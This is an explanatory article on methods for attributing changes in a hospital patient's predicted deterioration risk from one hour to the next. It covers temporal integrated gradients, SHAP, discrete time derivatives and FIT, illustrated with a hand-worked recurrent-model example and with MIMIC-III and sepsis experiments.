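# Explaining changes in a patient's predicted risk from one time step to the next

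## What is being explained when a patient's predicted risk is updated?

A clinical monitoring model estimates how likely a hospital patient is to deteriorate, for example by dying within the next day or developing sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. The model updates its estimate as measurements arrive, usually once an hour. When the estimate rises from 12% to 73%, staff may care more about why it rose than about the new value. Several research groups have built methods that try to explain this prediction change, which is the difference between a model's output at one time step and its output at an earlier step, usually the one before.

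New measurements are the most obvious cause of a change in a patient's predicted risk. Other causes depend on how hospital data reach the model and on what the model keeps from earlier hours.

### What the model receives each hour

The two main kinds of data from intensive care units (ICUs) are vital signs, such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, which are measured at the bedside, and laboratory results, such as lactate or blood pH, which require staff to draw a sample and send it off. In *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020) found that most patient records had new vital signs every hour and new laboratory values about once a day.

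A neural network needs a number in every cell of its input, so developers first sort the measurements into hourly bins. They differ in how they handle an hour with several heart rates. Reyna and colleagues took the median. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the explanation method FIT, used the average, and *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) kept the last value.

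Then come the gaps. A common remedy is forward-filling: where no new measurement exists, the feature keeps its last measured value. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, express it, in slightly different notation, as

x_t ← m_t x_t + (1 − m_t) x_s

where m_t is 1 if somebody measured the feature at hour t and 0 otherwise, and s is the last hour with a measurement. If a feature has no earlier value at all, Harutyunyan and colleagues insert a preset "normal" one. Tonekaboni and colleagues forward-filled laboratory results but gave missing vital signs an average value.

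Forward-filling can repeat a lactate result from seven in the morning until the next day, which makes an old result look current. Che and colleagues point out that a network given only the filled values cannot distinguish the copies from the original measurement. Developers can add a yes/no flag that marks real measurements, as Harutyunyan and colleagues do, but the flags also reveal how often a variable is missing, which Che and colleagues found correlates with mortality and diagnosis. A model with flags may therefore raise a patient's predicted risk because a doctor ordered a test, regardless of the result.

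### How earlier hours stay in the prediction

Many of these models are recurrent neural networks, which keep a hidden state h_t, a list of numbers that summarises the record so far. Each hour, the network combines the previous state h_(t-1) with the new row of inputs x_t to compute h_t. A final layer turns the state into a risk, typically through the sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

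Two designs are common. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU) the update is

h_t = (1 − z_t) h_(t-1) + z_t n_t

where n_t is a candidate for the new state and z_t, the update gate, lies between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 leaves the old state almost untouched, and a gate near 1 overwrites it. The network computes the gate afresh every hour from the new inputs and the old state, so how much of the past survives depends on what has just come in. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a separate memory cell, c_t = f_t c_(t-1) + i_t u_t. Here u_t is the candidate content, f_t sets how much of the old cell to keep and i_t how much of the new content to add. A further gate controls how much of the cell passes into the hidden state.

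A recurrent model can take in every observation so far, as the mortality model of Tonekaboni and colleagues does. Other systems read only a look-back window of the W most recent time steps. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) sets W to 48 hours for its clinical data, so the network processes the latest 48 rows at every update. Each hour a new row enters the window and the oldest leaves, so the risk can also change because a measurement from two days ago has dropped out.

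### Three hours of one patient

The following model is small enough to work by hand. Its hidden state is a single number, and it has two inputs, a heart-rate score a and a score b for a drop in blood pressure; for both, higher is worse. The rules are

h_t = 0.5 h_(t-1) + a_t + 2 b_t

risk_t = sigmoid(h_t − 3)

with h_0 = 0. Half of the old state survives each hour. A real GRU or LSTM would adjust that fraction as it went along.

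| Hour | a | b | h | Risk | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.119 | |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.731 | +0.612 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.500 | −0.231 |

Only part of the rise of 0.612 at hour 2 comes from the faster heart and the falling pressure. If both scores had stayed at their hour-1 values, h_2 would be 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and the risk would still have risen from 0.119 to 0.182. This increase of 0.063 needs no new information. It occurs because the hidden state keeps half of its hour-1 value and adds another score of 1. If the scores stayed at 1 and 0 permanently, h would approach 2 and the risk would approach 0.269. This is a delayed effect, the influence of a measurement on predictions at later time steps.

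Forward-filling can make the accumulation look like a deterioration. If nobody measures anything in hour 3, the model receives 1.5 and 1 again, h_3 becomes 5.5, and the risk rises from 0.731 to 0.924 without any new measurement. A look-back window can also change the risk. If the window is two hours long and the state starts from zero in each window, the actual hour-3 scores give a risk of 0.438 instead of 0.500, because hour 1 has left the window and no longer contributes to the state.

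### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

An attribution is a number that measures how much an input value contributed to a model's output, or to a change in that output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines the attributions of a prediction F(x) as a list with one number per input, always relative to a second input r, the baseline. Many methods aim for completeness, which means that the attributions add up exactly to the difference being explained, F(x) − F(r). Attributions describe the model, not the patient's body. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, warns that most attributions are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and data even more rarely satisfy. A model may give blood pressure the largest attribution even if raising the patient's blood pressure would not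 help.

The baseline is the reference input with which the method compares the actual input. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using one by noting that when people blame something for an outcome, they imagine the case without it. They suggest a black image as the baseline for a photograph. Patient data have no equivalent blank input; a heart rate of zero, for example, is not neutral. Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices as a vector of zeros, the population mean and samples from the training data. When developers have subtracted the mean from each feature, as Harutyunyan and colleagues do for numeric inputs, zero represents the average value. The patient's own previous values are another option, and perhaps a more natural one for explaining a change.

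Integrated gradients is the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose. A gradient is the slope of the output as one input changes slightly, and the slope at the actual input can mislead. Their example is a function that climbs from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1. A sigmoid flattens too, so gradients fade for a patient whose risk is already close to 1. The remedy is to walk in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulate the slopes on the way:

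IG_i = (x_i − r_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(r + α(x − r))/∂x_i dα

These attributions satisfy completeness. In the running example at hour 2, an all-zero baseline has a risk of 0.047, which leaves 0.684 to distribute. The hour-2 blood-pressure score receives 0.342, the hour-2 heart-rate score 0.256 and the hour-1 heart-rate score 0.085 (these sum to 0.683 because of rounding). If the baseline is instead a patient whose scores stayed at their hour-1 values, with a risk of 0.182, the hour-2 blood-pressure score receives 0.439, the hour-2 heart-rate score 0.110 and the hour-1 scores nothing. Changing only the baseline raises blood pressure's share from half to four fifths.

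Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a framework on them, SHAP, that gives each feature an importance value for a particular prediction. One way to picture the calculation is to switch the features on one at a time, in some order, and note how far each moves the output; the Shapley value of a feature is its average over all possible orders. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, an earlier paper by much the same team as *Delta-XAI*, use the form

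φ_j = (1/D) × Σ_S [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] / C(D−1, |S|)

where D is the number of features, S runs through every set of features without j, C(D−1, |S|) counts the sets of that size, and v(S) is the value of having only the features in S present. With the all-zero baseline, the hour-2 risk divides into 0.351, 0.254 and 0.078, close to what integrated gradients gave. The two can also part company. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x_1, x_2), with a baseline of zeros and an input of 1 and 3, Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients credits x_1 with everything while the Shapley approach gives each input a half. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

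The difficult part of computing a Shapley value is defining v(S), because this requires deciding how to represent an absent feature such as heart rate. One option is to insert reference values. Another is to average over the values that are plausible given the features still present. Sarpong and Commey note that the two options agree only when the features are independent, which heart rate and blood pressure are not. Choices like this have practical consequences. The survey cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

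KL divergence serves a different purpose. It measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)]

For a yes/no outcome, the sum has two terms, one for the risk and one for its complement. The result is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. It also depends on which distribution comes first. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the hour-2 prediction from the hour-1 prediction is 1.007, but in the reverse order it is 0.829. The fall from hour 2 to hour 3 also gives a positive value, 0.120. A method built on KL divergence, such as FIT, therefore measures how much a prediction moved but not in which direction.

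### Why high, why changed, and what mattered overall

If staff ask why the risk is high now, an answer divides the current output among the inputs. At hour 3, integrated gradients with the all-zero baseline gives 0.151 to the earlier blood-pressure drop, 0.151 to the new heart rate, 0.113 to the hour-2 heart rate and 0.038 to the hour-1 heart rate. All four values are positive, yet the risk has just fallen by 0.231, and none of them accounts for the fall. *Delta-XAI*, by Kim and colleagues, draws the same contrast with an invented sepsis patient whose risk goes from 10% to 90% and then to 70%. An ordinary explanation of the 70% still points to what made the patient ill, but the staff want to know what improved.

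Explaining why the risk has moved since the last step means explaining the difference between two outputs. An online explainer does this as the model updates its predictions, using only the data available so far. The choice of baseline is more likely to mislead here, because it can reverse the sign of an input's contribution. Between hours 2 and 3, the hidden state drops from 4 to 3 because the earlier hours lose 2 as the state decays and the new heart-rate score adds 1. Counted this way, the new heart rate pushed the risk up. Compared with the forward-filled heart-rate score of 1.5, however, the measured score of 1 pushed the risk down. Both statements are true of the model, but a nurse would take them as contradictory.

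A third request is to know which values in the whole record mattered for the prediction. A whole-sequence explainer marks these values once the record is complete. In a record that ends at hour 3, hour 2 should stand out, because its two scores supply 1.75 of the 3 units in the final state. This is useful for reviewing a case afterwards, but it does not explain to anyone at the bedside why the predicted risk rose at hour 2 and fell at hour 3.

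### The records behind the experiments

Two public collections of ICU data recur in the tests of these methods. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes 53,423 ICU stays of 38,597 adults at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Each hospital admission had an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements. The median ICU stay was only 2.1 days, so a 48-hour look-back window covers the entire stay in nearly half of the cases. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, is larger, with 94,458 ICU stays according to *M3*, a 2026 paper on querying clinical databases through language models, but the main comparisons of online explainers use MIMIC-III.

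The usual task on MIMIC-III is predicting decompensation, or rapid physical decline. Harutyunyan and colleagues created a benchmark for this task in which a model predicts every hour, from the fourth hour in the ICU onwards, whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours. About 2% of their 3.4 million hourly instances are positive. Both papers by Kim and colleagues use a version with about 2.5 million instances, 2.5% of them positive. Tonekaboni and colleagues use the same database for a different task, in which a GRU estimates the risk of death within 48 hours and updates that estimate hourly.

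These models make mistakes, and an attribution explains a model's output whether or not that output is correct. Harutyunyan and colleagues plotted the hourly predictions of their best decompensation model for 100 patients who died. For many of these patients, the predicted risk rose only in the last few hours, and for a few it was not high even in the last hour.

The second collection, PhysioNet 2019, comes from Reyna and colleagues' competition on early sepsis detection. It contains 40,336 public patient records from two US hospital systems, with hourly rows of eight vital signs, 26 laboratory variables and six demographic variables. Competitors had to predict sepsis between 6 and 12 hours before its onset. In the *DeltaSHAP* and *Delta-XAI* experiments, the task is to predict whether onset will occur within 12 hours, which gives about 1.1 million instances, again 2.5% positive.

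The onset label combines a rise in an organ-failure score with the time at which doctors suspected infection, which the competition's organisers inferred from orders for antibiotics and blood cultures. The label therefore partly reflects what staff did. Hospitals also collect data differently. The organisers held back records from a third hospital system, and the algorithms generally performed much worse there, especially those that had encoded one hospital's data-collection practices. For such a model, an accurate explanation of a jump in risk may reflect the ward's routine more than the patient's condition.

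## Why explain a rise in risk, and how was it first attempted?

A predicted sepsis risk of 50% is good news for a patient who was at 90% this morning and bad news for one who was at 10%. Kim and colleagues use this contrast in *Delta-XAI* to argue that clinicians need to know why a risk has changed. An explanation of the 50% alone could list the same measurements for both patients.

Clinicians had already asked for something similar. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed six ICU and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the ICU clinicians to imagine a tool that updates the risk of cardiac arrest every few minutes and raises an alarm about a patient who had not worried them. These clinicians wanted to see what change in the patient's state had led to the prediction. The researchers also concluded that an explanation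 should change noticeably when the prediction does. The sample was small, though, and most of the participants already knew a fair amount about clinical machine learning.

### Alerts about patients who are already ill

Hospitals often set an alert to fire when a model's predicted risk passes a threshold. Very ill patients can stay above the threshold for days, so the alert keeps firing for patients whom staff are already treating. Staff may then start to ignore it, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes this at the paediatric ICU of Mott Children's Hospital, where sepsis alerts fired more than twice as often as desirable. The alerts often came after the bedside team had recognised severe sepsis, and routine respiratory therapy triggered about 15% of them.

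Some hospitals temporarily mute repeat alerts, but this can silence useful ones. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated muting for ESMv2, a sepsis model, at one regional health system. The model's AUC fell to 0.53. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC probably fell because patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger false alarms early on, and these mute the alerts closer to onset.

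Another option is to alert staff when the risk rises instead of whenever it is high. Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues at Google (2019) took this approach in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, reasoning that after a recent rise, doctors may still be able to do something about its cause. A doctor who receives such an alert needs to know what is new since the last visit. There may be dozens or hundreds of new results, and in a critically ill patient many are abnormal for reasons unrelated to the alert, so highlighting every abnormal value would not help much.

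Hardt and colleagues presented explaining changes in predicted risk as a new problem, since earlier work had concentrated on single predictions. The risk rises from p_(t0) at the last visit, time t_0, to p_(t1) at the alert, time t_1, and a method must weight every measured value by its relevance to the rise. The doctor sees only the few values with the highest weights. These can be laboratory results or vital signs but not drugs, because a drug such as norepinephrine, which doctors give to patients in shock, accompanies a high risk of death without causing it.

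Their network is an LSTM that reads one result at a time instead of one row per hour. Each step contains the value, a flag for the type of test and the time since the previous step. The network therefore produces a new predicted risk after every result, which one of their methods relies on.

### Gradients of the new results

Hardt and colleagues' simplest method, which they call time-restricted gradients, takes the gradient of the current risk with respect to each earlier input, ∂p_(t1)/∂x_t, and sets it to zero for everything that arrived before t_0. The assumption behind the restriction is that recent events explain a recent change.

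In the running example at hour 2, the risk is 0.731, and its slope with respect to the hidden state is 0.731 × (1 − 0.731) = 0.197. The hidden state includes the heart-rate score once and the blood-pressure score twice, so their gradients are 0.197 and 0.393. The hour-1 scores have gradients of 0.098 and 0.197, but the time restriction removes them.

These numbers measure how sensitive the model is, not what happened to the patient. If the blood pressure had not dropped at hour 2, the hidden state would be 2 instead of 4, and the risk would be 0.269. But the sigmoid happens to be equally steep at both points, so the gradients would still be 0.197 and 0.393, and blood pressure would still top the list.

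### Temporal integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid this problem because they multiply the accumulated slopes by the difference between the actual value and a baseline. Hardt and colleagues adapted the method to changes over time by using the same patient with results unchanged since the last visit as the baseline. In their example, a patient now has a temperature of 102°F (38.9°C), and a slightly higher or lower temperature might barely affect the risk. But if the patient had 98°F (36.7°C) at the last visit, the path between the two values crosses the fever threshold of 100.4°F (38.0°C), where the risk may respond strongly, and a gradient at 102°F would not capture that response.

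To build the baseline, they leave everything up to t_0 as it was and replace each later result with the last value of the same test known at t_0. Suppose a patient's temperature is 99°F at noon, 100.1°F at one o'clock, 100.2°F at two and 100.9°F at three. To explain a change in risk between half past one and three, the baseline is 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. The attribution of feature i at time t is then

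(x_(t,i) − b_(t,i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂p_(t1)(b + α(x − b))/∂x_(t,i) dα

where x is the actual sequence and b the baseline. Results from before the visit receive nothing, because x and b are identical there. The baseline also keeps the actual times and types of the measurements and changes only their values. If the mere fact that a doctor ordered a test raised the risk, the rise is present in both sequences and no result gets credit for it. SWING, the later method of Kim and colleagues, also takes its baseline from the patient's own past.

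In the running example, where the last visit was at hour 1, this baseline produced the attributions of 0.110 to heart rate and 0.439 to blood pressure. They add up to 0.549, but the risk rose by 0.612.

The missing 0.063 is not an arithmetical error. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, but only with respect to the difference between the actual patient and the baseline patient, and both of these risks belong to hour 2. The baseline patient's risk has itself moved since hour 1, from 0.119 to 0.182, because the hidden state was still building up. The full change therefore has two parts:

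0.731 − 0.119 = (0.731 − 0.182) + (0.182 − 0.119)

Temporal integrated gradients divide the first bracket among the new results and leave out the second, which is the delayed effect of the data the model already had at hour 1. If both scores had stayed the same, the actual and baseline patients would be identical, so every attribution would be zero even though the risk had risen by 0.063.

The mismatch can also go the other way. Between hours 2 and 3 the risk falls by 0.231, from 0.731 to 0.500. The baseline patient keeps the hour-2 scores for another hour and reaches a risk of 0.924. Relative to that baseline, the slower heart accounts for −0.085 and the recovered blood pressure for −0.339, a total of −0.424. A nurse shown these amounts would read that blood pressure alone had lowered the risk by 34 percentage points, when the total fall was only 23. Hardt and colleagues explain only increases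 and show doctors the selected results without amounts, so the mismatch does little harm in their setting, but it matters if someone wants to show amounts next to the measurements.

### Crediting each result with the step in risk

Because their network updates the risk after every result, Hardt and colleagues could also try a much simpler method. The weight of the result that arrives at step t is the change in risk at that step, p_t − p_(t-1), and all other features receive zero for that step. They call these weights discrete time derivatives. The weights since the last visit always add up to the full prediction change, because the intermediate risks cancel:

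(p_(t0+1) − p_(t0)) + (p_(t0+2) − p_(t0+1)) + … + (p_(t1) − p_(t1−1)) = p_(t1) − p_(t0)

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Another advantage is that the weight of an old result never changes when new results come in, so a doctor who looks again an hour later sees the same numbers for the earlier results.

However, the method credits a result with the whole change in risk at its step, including delayed effects of earlier results, so the order in which results arrive can change the credit each one gets. Suppose that in the running example the two hour-2 scores reach the model separately, that the old state decays once at the start of the hour, and that each score keeps its hour-1 value until its update arrives. If heart rate arrives first, the risk rises from 0.119 to 0.269 and then to 0.731, so heart rate gets 0.150 and blood pressure 0.462. If blood pressure arrives first, it gets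 0.503 and heart rate gets 0.109. The total is 0.612 either way, but the first score to arrive is also credited with a rise of 0.063 that neither score caused.

Noise is another problem. If the risk jitters from one result to the next, the largest steps may mean very little. Hardt and colleagues therefore trained a version of the network with a smoothing loss, an extra penalty of

η Σ_t (p_t − p_(t−1))²

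which punishes the network for changing its prediction. With η = 0.005, one patient's risk curve lost much of its noise and kept its shape, although the whole curve moved down. Hardt and colleagues argue that the lower level may not matter for explanations that use only differences in risk.

Smoothing has a cost when the change is real. Teinemaa, Dumas and colleagues (2017), in *Temporal Stability in Predictive Process Monitoring*, studied it for models that follow cases such as loan applications and hospital stays. They define temporal stability as 1 minus the average absolute difference between successive predictions. The running example scores 0.579, while a model that never changed its prediction would score a perfect 1, however useless it was. Instead of retraining the model, they smoothed its output with

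s_t = (1 − α) p_t + α s_(t−1)

where a larger α gives more weight to the past. Across 12 prediction tasks, three of them about patients with sepsis symptoms at a Dutch hospital, smoothing made the predictions steadier and slightly less accurate. They also illustrate the delay with an invented case in which the prediction jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 after an informative event. With α = 0.8, the smoothed value is only 0.58 after that event.

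When the goal is to explain changes in risk, a delay can be worse than a small loss of accuracy. If α is 0.5 in the running example and the smoothed series starts at 0.119, the smoothed risk rises from 0.425 at hour 2 to 0.463 at hour 3, while the model's own output falls from 0.731 to 0.500. An explanation of the smoothed curve would have to account for a deterioration that the model no longer predicts. The smoothing loss instead changes the network itself, but it also discourages sudden jumps, including those that an alert should catch.

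### The methods in a linear model

Hardt and colleagues also analysed their methods in a model that is simple enough to solve on paper, a linear dynamical system:

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t

p_t = ½ ‖h_t‖²

The matrix A determines how the old state carries over, B determines how new inputs enter, and ‖h_t‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the state. The running example updates its state the same way, with A = 0.5, but computes the risk by applying a sigmoid to the state instead of squaring it.

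By the time an input from step t influences the state at t_1, A has multiplied it t_1 − t times. Its gradient is therefore

∂p_(t1)/∂x_t = h_(t1)ᵀ A^(t1−t) B

If A is 0.5, an input from ten steps ago has less than a thousandth of the weight of a new one. If A is 1.1, the older input has 2.6 times the weight of the new one. Plain gradients therefore tend to give the most weight to either the newest inputs or very old ones. This matters especially for a network that reads one result per step, because a patient can easily accumulate 40 steps between two visits. The time restriction discards the very old inputs, and the design of LSTMs reduces the problem, but neither guarantees that the remaining results are compared fairly.

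For integrated gradients, the slope changes at a constant rate along the path from the baseline to the actual input, so its average is the slope halfway between them:

½ (h_(t1)[b] + h_(t1)[x])ᵀ A^(t1−t) B

Here h_(t1)[b] and h_(t1)[x] are the final states for the baseline and the actual sequence. Hardt and colleagues concede that the result in this model differs little from the plain gradient. The advantage over the plain gradient comes from the choice of baseline and from curved functions such as the sigmoid. Multiplying the formula by x_t − b_t and adding up over all steps gives ½‖h_(t1)[x]‖² − ½‖h_(t1)[b]‖², the difference between two risks at t_1. This confirms the point about the missing 0.063, because the earlier risk p_(t0) does not appear.

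For time derivatives, they use a continuous version of the model, in which the rate of change of the risk is

h_tᵀ A h_(t−1) + h_tᵀ B x_t

The first term comes from the old state and the second from the new input. The discrete method attributes both to the new input, which is why the order of arrival mattered in the running example.

### What doctors thought of the selected results

Hardt and colleagues tested the methods on models trained to predict death during the hospital stay, using more than 50,000 hospitalisations from MIMIC-III that each lasted longer than 24 hours. About 8% of the patients died. The researchers assumed that a doctor had finished rounds 12 hours after admission, and recomputed the risk every two hours until the evening handover at 24 hours. An alert fired if the risk had grown at least 1.5-fold and reached at least 0.2. They picked patients at random from those with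 a first alert and at least 40 new events, since a doctor could just read a shorter list.

They compared their own methods with attention and with two statistics, the odds ratio and the Rothman index. An attention network learns how much weight to give each step when it forms a prediction, and those weights can serve as an explanation. The odds ratio is the odds of death when a test result falls within a given range, such as high temperatures, divided by the odds when it falls outside that range. The Rothman index, as they define it, is the risk of death for results in a range divided by the risk for the average value of that test. Both statistics come from simple counts over the dataset.

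A patient whose heart rate has been high all day would receive a high odds ratio at every measurement, even though nothing has changed. Hardt and colleagues therefore also tested "time-diffed" versions, which subtract the highest weight the same test had before the visit.

One ICU doctor and two medical students together assessed 40 alerts and rated more than 800 results. They could see each patient's chart up to the time of the rounds. They then saw the new results selected by the different methods, in random order, and rated on a five-point scale how likely each was to indicate that the patient had got worse. A rise in lactate from 1.4 to 3, for instance, deserved the top score. The researchers counted a result as correct if it received one of the two highest scores. The table shows the share of correct results among each method's top three and the outcome of a separate test on kidney injury.

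| Method | Mortality: precision of top three | 95% interval | Kidney injury: precision of top one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrated gradients | 57% | 47–68% | 55% |
| Odds ratio, time-restricted | 52% | 42–62% | 53% |
| Rothman index, time-diffed | 52% | 42–63% | 44% |
| Odds ratio, time-diffed | 52% | 39–63% | 40% |
| Time derivatives, smoothed | 40% | 30–50% | 47% |
| Attention, time-restricted | 33% | 23–43% | 30% |
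| Gradients, time-restricted | 31% | 23–39% | 52% |
| Random choice | 24% | 16–33% | 10% |

Temporal integrated gradients scored highest, averaging between one and two convincing results out of three. They clearly beat random choice, plain gradients and attention. Their lead over the odds ratio and the Rothman index is small, and the intervals overlap almost completely. All methods were tested on the same 40 alerts, so a patient-by-patient comparison might have distinguished them better, but the paper reports only a separate interval for each method.

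The odds ratio and the Rothman index performed well even though neither uses the network. They pick results that tend to be associated with death in the dataset, and the raters found about half of these convincing. The raters were judging whether a result was bad news for the patient rather than whether the model had reacted to it, so a method could score well by finding worrying results that the model had ignored.

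The experiment's design makes it even harder to judge faithfulness, because the model that triggered the alerts was not one of the models that the methods explained. Hardt and colleagues used separate models so that the quality of the alerts would not affect the comparison of explanations, and they acknowledge that the explanations may not be faithful to the alerts. The explained models also differed from one another, since attention and smoothing each require their own network. The precision figures therefore compare how useful the listed results might be to a doctor, and don't measure how well they explain why a particular model raised its estimate.

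In one patient with presumed sepsis, the predicted risk rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. The time-diffed odds ratio, one of the better methods, selected a temperature of 102.8°F (39.3°C), low urine output and an oxygen saturation of 100%. The rater accepted the first two, although the patient had already had a temperature of 100.8°F (38.2°C) and low urine output. The oxygen saturation had not changed. The method probably selected it because patients on ventilators, who are at higher risk anyway, often have such high readings.

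Temporal integrated gradients also identified low urine output, but the other two findings were a diastolic blood pressure of 55 mmHg and a mean blood pressure of 74 mmHg. Neither value would necessarily call for emergency action on its own. But this patient's pressures had been 72 and 95 mmHg for several hours before, and the raters accepted all three findings as evidence of deterioration. Comparing the patient's values with earlier ones revealed a drop that general thresholds would miss. This is only one case, and it is odd because the risk rose by a factor of only 1.38, which would not have met the study's own alert rule. The percentages may come from a different model from the one that triggered the alerts.

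### A test with a known answer

Hardt and colleagues trained models to detect acute kidney injury. They counted a patient as positive if creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, had risen by at least 0.3 mg/dl within 48 hours, or if urine output had stayed below 25 ml an hour for six hours. Because these measurements determine the label, the researchers could test explanations without relying on anyone's opinion. An explanation counted as correct if the input it ranked highest was any recent creatinine or urine output value.

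On 100 randomly chosen positive cases, temporal integrated gradients were right 55% of the time, the time-restricted odds ratio 53% and time-restricted gradients 52%. The standard error is about five percentage points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Plain gradients were now among the best methods after being close to random choice in the mortality test, and attention remained well behind, so a method's rank in one task evidently does not carry over to another.

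Even the best method missed in 45 of 100 cases, though some of these misses may not be the method's fault. The definition of kidney injury determines which measurements produce the label, but a network may rely on others. For example, the networks also received blood urea nitrogen, which often rises along with creatinine when the kidneys fail. If a network had learned to rely on blood urea nitrogen, a faithful explanation would identify it, and that answer would be counted as wrong in the test.

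### The same question for wind turbines

In an MIT master's thesis, *Why did the prediction change?*, Wang (2024) asked the same question about machines. Engineers at a wind-power company had models that predicted when a turbine's brake pads would fail, and they wanted to know, for example, why a prediction had changed drastically over a weekend. The models are XGBoost classifiers, which combine many decision trees and have no hidden state. Each classifier takes 318 features that summarise the turbine's history up to a given moment.

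Wang computes SHAP contributions at two moments, subtracts one set from the other and sorts the features by the size of the difference. The engineer sees the old and new feature values side by side. In one example, the predicted probability of failure fell by 5.5 percentage points between 10 and 30 January 2020, and the contributions of the three features with the largest differences all changed sign. A contribution can change even when the feature's own value has not, because it also depends on the values of the other features. Wang suggests that engineers investigate cases where a contribution changes a lot but the feature's value and the prediction barely change.

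A turbine forecast can also change because a different model produced it, a cause the hospital studies do not discuss. Engineers may want to follow the forecast for one fixed date as it approaches, but Wang trained separate models for different lead times. A forecast for 21 January made on 1 January therefore comes from the 20-day model, and one made on 11 January comes from the 10-day model. Hospital models that predict death within the next 24 hours have a related problem, since each update covers a slightly later 24-hour period. Hardt and colleagues avoided both problems by predicting death at any point during the hospital stay. Wang's thesis describes the display and the reasoning behind it but leaves the evaluation of the explanations to future work.

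## How does FIT score the newest measurements?

FIT (Feature Importance in Time) needs only a model's predictions, whereas temporal integrated gradients require gradients from inside the network. Tonekaboni and colleagues introduced FIT in 2020, reasoning that if a new measurement is responsible for a change in prediction, the model should reach nearly the same new prediction with that measurement as its only new information. FIT therefore keeps one of the hour's measurements, replaces the others with plausible values and checks how close the model gets to its actual new prediction. It repeats this for every feature and every hour.

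### Two shifts and their difference

Let p_t be the model's prediction at time t and p_(t−1) its prediction one step earlier. Let S be the feature or set of features under examination, and let p_S be the prediction when the model sees the full record up to t−1 but only the features in S at time t. The FIT score is

I(S, t) = KL(p_t ‖ p_(t−1)) − KL(p_t ‖ p_S)

The first term, the total shift, measures how far the prediction has moved since the last step. The second, the unexplained shift, is the distance that remains when only S is observed. If S alone reproduces the new prediction, the unexplained shift is zero and S's score equals the total shift.

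In the running example, the risk rises from 0.119 to 0.731 at hour 2. The total shift is 1.007 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. For now, we assume that an unobserved score keeps its hour-1 value, which is 1 for heart rate and 0 for blood pressure.

| New scores the model sees at hour 2 | Risk | Unexplained shift | FIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.182 | 0.716 | 0.291 |
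| Heart rate only | 0.269 | 0.462 | 0.545 |
| Blood pressure only | 0.622 | 0.026 | 0.980 |
| Both | 0.731 | 0 | 1.007 |

Blood pressure ranks first, as it did with temporal integrated gradients. But the two scores add up to 1.525, about 50% more than the total shift, so FIT does not satisfy completeness. One reason is that KL divergence shrinks quickly as two predictions approach each other. Blood pressure alone brings the risk to 0.622 and removes almost all of the divergence, leaving only 0.026 for heart rate to account for if it is added second. Heart rate scores much higher than that because FIT tests it on its own, when the gap between the predictions is still large.

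Another reason appears in the first row of the table, where observing nothing new still scores 0.291 because the delayed effect of hour 1 alone takes the risk to 0.182. FIT includes this effect in every feature's score, whereas temporal integrated gradients left it out.

This depends on how one reads p_(t−1). It could mean a forecast for hour 2 that uses only the data from hour 1, which would require running the model on a row of plausible hour-2 values, or it could mean the prediction the model issued at hour 1. Tonekaboni and colleagues' algorithm uses the issued prediction. With the forecast, the reference risk in the example would be 0.182, observing nothing new would score exactly zero, and the scores would be 0.689 for blood pressure and 0.254 for heart rate. These two scores would still not sum to the total shift, which would be 0.716.

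One argument for using the issued prediction is that staff saw it an hour ago. The choice does not affect how features rank within a single hour, because it changes every feature's score by the same amount. That amount varies from hour to hour, so the choice does affect comparisons of scores from different hours.

### Positive, zero and negative scores

The score can also be written as a single sum, because the part of the two KL divergences that depends only on p_t cancels:

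I(S, t) = Σ_y p_t(y) log [p_S(y) / p_(t−1)(y)]

A positive score means that the prediction made after observing S is closer to the current prediction than the previous prediction was. A score of zero means that it is equally close, and a negative score means that it is further away. The score cannot exceed the total shift, but it can fall far below zero.

Like KL divergence, the score does not show whether the risk went up or down. At hour 3, when the risk falls from 0.731 to 0.500, the total shift is 0.120. Given only the recovered blood pressure, the model predicts 0.622, and blood pressure scores 0.089. Blood pressure also had a positive score at hour 2, when it raised the risk.

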